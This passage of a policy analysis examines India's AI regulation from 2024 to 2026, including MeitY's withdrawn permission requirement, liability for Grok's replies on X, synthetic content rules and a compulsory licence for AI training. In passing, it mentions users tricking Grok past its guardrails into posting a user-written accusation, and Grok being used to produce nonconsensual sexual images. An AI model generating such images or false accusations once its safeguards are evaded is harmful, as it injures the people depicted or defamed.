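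Some of the March demands pass this test. Asking a company to stop its chatbot from producing unlawful text arguably applies the existing duty to make reasonable efforts against prohibited material. A warning that answers may be wrong is less closely tied to the rules, but a careful company might still give its users one.

Prior permission is different because it determines whether a company may offer a product at all. Suppose a start-up in Chennai builds a chatbot that answers questions about income tax in Tamil. Under the due diligence rules, the company can launch it at any time, and if the chatbot later produces something unlawful, a court can ask whether the company made reasonable efforts to prevent it. Under the March notice, the company would have needed an official's approval before anyone used the chatbot.

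The notice did not define "unreliable", so the start-up could not have been sure whether it had to apply for permission. All language models make mistakes, and the labelling clause referred to the "inherent fallibility" of their output. Read literally, the permission clause could have covered every chatbot in India.

Elsewhere in the same Act, Parliament explicitly created a licensing scheme for companies that issue digital signature certificates. The Act specifies who may apply, how an official decides, when the official may suspend a licence and where a company can appeal. Section 79 has nothing comparable. If its due diligence condition already allowed the ministry to require permission for software, that power would be much broader than the one Parliament spelled out for digital signatures.

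The ministry's best reply is that "reasonable efforts" can include not releasing a product that the company knows to be unsafe, and that asking the ministry first is one way to show care. This would justify inviting companies to consult officials, but not requiring them to, since a company could show the same care by testing its model thoroughly and keeping records of the results.

The threat behind the notice, the loss of safe harbour, was also weaker for chatbots than for social media. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its maker may never have had that protection. Without it, the maker would face ordinary liability for those answers, whether or not it had permission.

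### The government's defence and the replacement of 15 March

Start-ups reacted angrily. Some complained that the requirement "kills startups" and favoured giant corporations that could afford the testing and the wait for approval, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*. On 4 March the junior minister for electronics and IT, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on X that the advisory applied only to "significant platforms", not to start-ups.

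The exemption was not in the notice, which addressed all intermediaries and platforms. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* questioned the legal standing of a statement on the minister's personal account and pointed out that nobody had defined "significant" for this purpose. The 2021 rules do define a "significant social media intermediary", as one with more than five million registered users in India, but a chatbot is not a social network. A start-up would have had to choose between following the notice and relying on the minister's post, which contradicted it.

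Chandrasekhar also justified the permission requirement by pointing to platforms' legal risk. Indian criminal law can make them liable for unlawful content, and they can lose safe harbour over it. He argued that a company could protect itself by getting the government's permission before putting "lab level" AI on the public internet, so permission would serve as a kind of insurance rather than a licence.

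The ministry's permission might not have protected a company in court. Section 79 does not make such permission a defence, so a court hearing a case about a defamatory or fraudulent answer would not have had to take it into account. The minister's explanation also made permission sound optional, while the notice used the word "must". The minister did raise a real problem, though. A company that releases a poorly tested model to millions of people can do a lot of harm before anyone sues, and safe harbour is poorly suited to dealing with that.

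On 15 March, MeitY replaced the notice with a version that dropped the permission requirement, as IAPP reported, but still asked companies to label unreliable models. ISAS described it as a return to self-regulation, with AI companies responsible for developing and using their products carefully. The Chennai start-up no longer had to wait for an official's approval, but was still asked to warn users.

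The Carnegie Endowment reported that the withdrawal followed sharp criticism. Bal was one of many critics and commentators, and there is no sign that her article had more influence than the others. The start-ups had objected within days. Mishi Choudhary, the founder of SFLC.in, accepted that some oversight was necessary but warned against heavy-handed rules that could hold the industry back, according to SFLC.in's *MeitY’s advisory on AI models*. Tech Policy Press called the notice "ill-conceived and poorly drafted".

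Some critics proposed alternatives. CeRAI's April 2024 essay *Beyond the AI Advisory* proposed a framework in which several agencies would coordinate AI policy across sectors. Until that existed, the government would encourage platforms to report their internal test results so that independent experts could evaluate them. Such reporting would address poorly tested models more directly than a permission rule with no stated criteria, and officials would not need to approve each launch. But companies would choose which tests to run and which results to report, so a company with a bad model would have little reason to take part.

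## Positions on AI in 2025 and 2026

Bal wrote about AI again in April 2025, in two articles on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. BasisPoint Insight published the first on 7 April and ThePrint published the second on 8 April. These articles and a newspaper article on copyright that December are the main evidence of her views on AI in this period. No AI papers under the Centre's own name were found from 2025 or 2026, though it may have published some.

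### Grok and "adaptive" policy

X users can ask Grok questions in public threads, where its answers appear as posts. In March 2025 these answers became a talking point in Indian politics. Waghre (2025) described them in *X in India* as ostensibly witty replies that seemed to dispute right-wing and far-right narratives. Hindi (2025) reported in *Pal*, a University of Michigan news item, that Grok had repeatedly criticised the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party and become a favourite of Prime Minister Modi's critics.

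MeitY said it was talking to X about how Grok generates replies and what data it was trained on. X was already in dispute with the government. Waghre noted that in the same week, X objected to what it saw as misuse of the Information Technology Act to create an extra process for blocking posts.

Bal (2025) observed that Grok would answer questions that other chatbots typically refuse, and that it seemed to mirror the user's tone. The first observation points to xAI's responsibility for Grok's replies, since the company decides how much Grok will refuse. The second makes the user partly responsible when an insulting question gets an insulting answer.

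In ThePrint, Bal called for an adaptive approach, with rules that take account of context and recognise that platforms, developers and users share responsibility. She gave the example of a historian who lawfully asks a chatbot for samples of hate speech to use in a book. Someone else could use the same chatbot to incite violence. A rule against the output itself would stop both, so Bal thought officials might have to judge such matters case by case.

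Bal's example of a reactionary policy was MeitY's attempt to license AI models, which would have covered even the customer service bots in food delivery apps. The criticism is fair, because the March 2024 advisory made no exception for harmless uses. But she dated the licensing attempt to 2023 and described it as a response to deepfakes, apparently confusing it with the ministry's December 2023 notice on misinformation. She also left out that MeitY dropped the permission requirement within two weeks, which is some evidence that the ministry can correct itself.

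Bal also argued that a rude reply about a political leader is not unlawful merely because it is rude, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. Article 19(2) of the Constitution lets the government restrict speech on only eight grounds, including defamation and public order. The Supreme Court had made clear in March 2025 that the government has no obligation to restrict speech just because it might offend the majority.

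She overstated the law when she added that a competent court must decide whether speech is unlawful, because a government notification can also require a platform to remove a post if the platform wants to keep its safe harbour.

The article's main weakness is that Bal did not say what adaptive rules would contain. Judging each case on its facts resembles her position on competition law, where she preferred enforcement after the fact to duties set in advance. The drawback of both is that a victim has to bring a case and wait for the result, and a small developer may learn what the law requires only after somebody has sued.

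### Who is liable for a defamatory reply?

Suppose an X user asks Grok whether a phone shop is trustworthy. Grok replies publicly that the police arrested the owner for selling stolen phones. The claim is false, and the owner sues X.

X could argue that the reply is a user's content because the user started the exchange, chose the subject and caused the post to appear, while X only ran the service. Bal herself wrote that users and the system both help create what Grok posts. If a court accepted this argument, safe harbour would protect X as long as it took the reply down when ordered to.

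The owner would answer that the reply is X's own content. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects intermediaries from liability for third-party information, but the user supplied only a question. The accusation came from a system that X's parent company designed and X deployed, so on this view X is like a newspaper that printed the claim itself.

The owner has the better argument. Defamation depends on the accusation, and the user made none. Grok's tendency to mirror tone changes little, because a rude question may prompt a rude answer but does not supply a false claim of an arrest. Bal also stressed the intent behind content, which matters a great deal for incitement, but a plaintiff in a civil defamation case does not generally have to prove that the publisher meant harm.

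Takedown is also a poor remedy for a chatbot's mistakes. Even after X deletes an accusation generated by Grok, the model may generate it again for the next person who asks, whereas a user's deleted accusation is gone unless somebody reposts it.

The answer changes if the user tricks Grok into posting an accusation that the user wrote, because Grok has then done little more than copy it. Bal suggested that safe harbour might be appropriate where sophisticated users get round a system's guardrails, since developers cannot foresee every such attack. That is reasonable if the protection depends on how good the guardrails were, because otherwise a careless developer would get the same protection as a careful one.

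Within a year, Grok was at the centre of a much more serious case. Users had it create sexually explicit images of women and children without consent, and shared them on X. Deshpande and Anam (2026), in *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India's Response to the Grok Debacle*, called this a direct result of adding image generation and editing to the chatbot, and treated Grok as a powerful tool released without safeguards. By their account, users had no safeguards to defeat, so Bal's concession would not have helped xAI.

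Bal also asked whether the rules would differ for Perplexity, another company's AI service that operates on X. They probably would, because a reply by Perplexity is third-party content to X, so X could claim safe harbour and leave Perplexity responsible for the reply. X might argue that xAI is a separate legal entity too, but this would be harder to sustain for a chatbot that X itself deploys. If both chatbots made the same false accusation in one thread, the shop owner could therefore have to sue a different company for each.

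### The 2025 guidelines and the 2026 content rules

Seven months after the Grok articles, MeitY adopted a general approach close to the one Bal had recommended. It released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, and its top civil servant, S. Krishnan, stressed that the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The Centre is not known to have responded to the guidelines, and nothing suggests that Bal's articles shaped them.

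The Esya Centre also has no known response to the synthetic content rules, which took effect on 20 February 2026 and fit Bal's views less well. Platforms must install tools to detect and label synthetic material and be ready to remove illegal content within three hours, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. In 2023 Bal wanted the state to fund detection, whereas the rules leave platforms to provide it. Three hours also gives a platform very little time to weigh the context of a post or contest an order. But a fake sexual image can do most of its damage on the first day, and a careful ruling months later does little for the person in it.

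### Royalties for AI training

Bal responded to the government's copyright plan. On 8 December 2025 the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), part of the commerce ministry, published the first part of a working paper, *One Nation, One License, One Payment*. According to the European Commission, the department's committee had rejected both a free exception for AI training, which large technology companies favoured, and voluntary licensing, which creators favoured.

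Under the plan, AI developers would get a blanket licence to train on any copyrighted work they lawfully accessed, and rights holders could not opt out. A new central body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would set the payments and distribute them each year through copyright societies. Only registered works would qualify, according to SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026). Takshashila (2026), a policy research institution that commented on the paper, reported that developers would owe a percentage of their global revenue.

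Bal replied on 16 December in The Indian Express, under a headline that India was "doing it wrong". She objected, among other things, that the money might never reach creators. Takshashila cited her point that Indian welfare boards have a poor record of paying out what they collect, with Rs 5,200 crore (52 billion rupees) in a labour welfare fund as the example. She also worried about giving more power to royalty-collecting societies because of their "history of extortion and limited representation", in SpicyIP's summary.

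The comparison with the welfare fund is loose, because a welfare board has to find eligible workers, while a copyright society starts with a list of members and their works. It is closer for people who belong to no society. A blogger who writes in Marathi, for example, could not refuse to let an AI company train on her posts, and to receive anything she would have to register her work and accept whatever share the distribution formula gave her. The lawyer Rahul Matthan, whom Takshashila cites, similarly predicted that much of the revenue would end up in a "black box" from which most individual artists could claim nothing.

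The blogger would not necessarily do better without the plan. AI companies have little reason to negotiate with individual bloggers, and SpicyIP, though critical of the plan, agreed with DPIIT that arranging so many voluntary licences would be prohibitively expensive. Takshashila proposed that developers could use public material unless its owner had attached a machine-readable refusal, and that cooperatives should bargain for groups of creators. Under that proposal, the blogger could refuse, but she would be paid only if a cooperative accepted her and found a buyer.

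Supporters of the licence also argue that delay would harm India. In May 2026, BasisPoint Insight's *Haunsla, Eendhan, Badla* argued that the United States can tolerate legal uncertainty because its companies already dominate AI. India could end up with creative industries that earn nothing from AI training and domestic AI companies that still do not know what the law allows. Bal's objections concern how the money would be collected and distributed, so they are not a response to this argument. A better-run collecting society or an independent audit might resolve them while keeping the licence in place.

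Her position is consistent with the Centre's 2020 reply on non-personal data, in which it preferred voluntary licences at negotiated prices to compulsory sharing. It does not appear to favour one industry, because under compulsory licensing technology companies would dislike paying royalties, and film studios and publishers would dislike losing the right to refuse.

The plan had not become law by May 2026, when commentators were still debating whether to legislate. Bal was one of many critics, so any later change to the plan would be difficult to trace to her. Others objected to the lack of an opt-out, the plan's constitutional basis and the government's capacity to run it.

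### The proposed AI law

The government moved away from its preference for guidelines in October 2026. On 8 October the electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the "time has come" to regulate AI, as reported in Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026), and promised a consultation paper within a month. The paper would cover AI safety, deepfakes and harm to users, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). On 23 October he said AI's risks now warranted a law, months after the government had said it did not need one covering all sectors, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

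On 6 December the consultation paper was about four weeks late. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that MeitY attributed the delay to those developments, and also mentioned global concern about AI and encryption.

Neither the Centre nor Bal is known to have commented publicly on the proposed law. The delay leaves general AI policy based on the non-binding guidelines for now, which is consistent with the light regulation both have argued for. The delay also fits the Centre's January 2021 advice that the committee on non-personal data commission studies before proposing a law. But MeitY has not given up the idea of legislation, and its reason for postponing the consultation could lead it to propose stricter rules.

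Bal's published arguments on AI regulation mainly concern chatbot output, deepfakes, and the burden of licensing on harmless products. They do not address a model that could help someone break the encryption protecting bank payments. Case-by-case liability works poorly for that kind of harm because the losses could far exceed what any developer could pay, and a court could not reverse them.

A law could address her objection to blanket rules by placing heavier duties on riskier systems. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) recommended borrowing this design from the European Union's AI Act and holding the state to the same standard as business. A food delivery company's customer service bot would then face few or no duties, while the developer of a highly capable model might have to test it before release. Such a law would be much narrower than the March 2024 permission requirement,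 but it would still be regulation in advance, which Bal opposed when India considered copying Europe's rules for large platforms.
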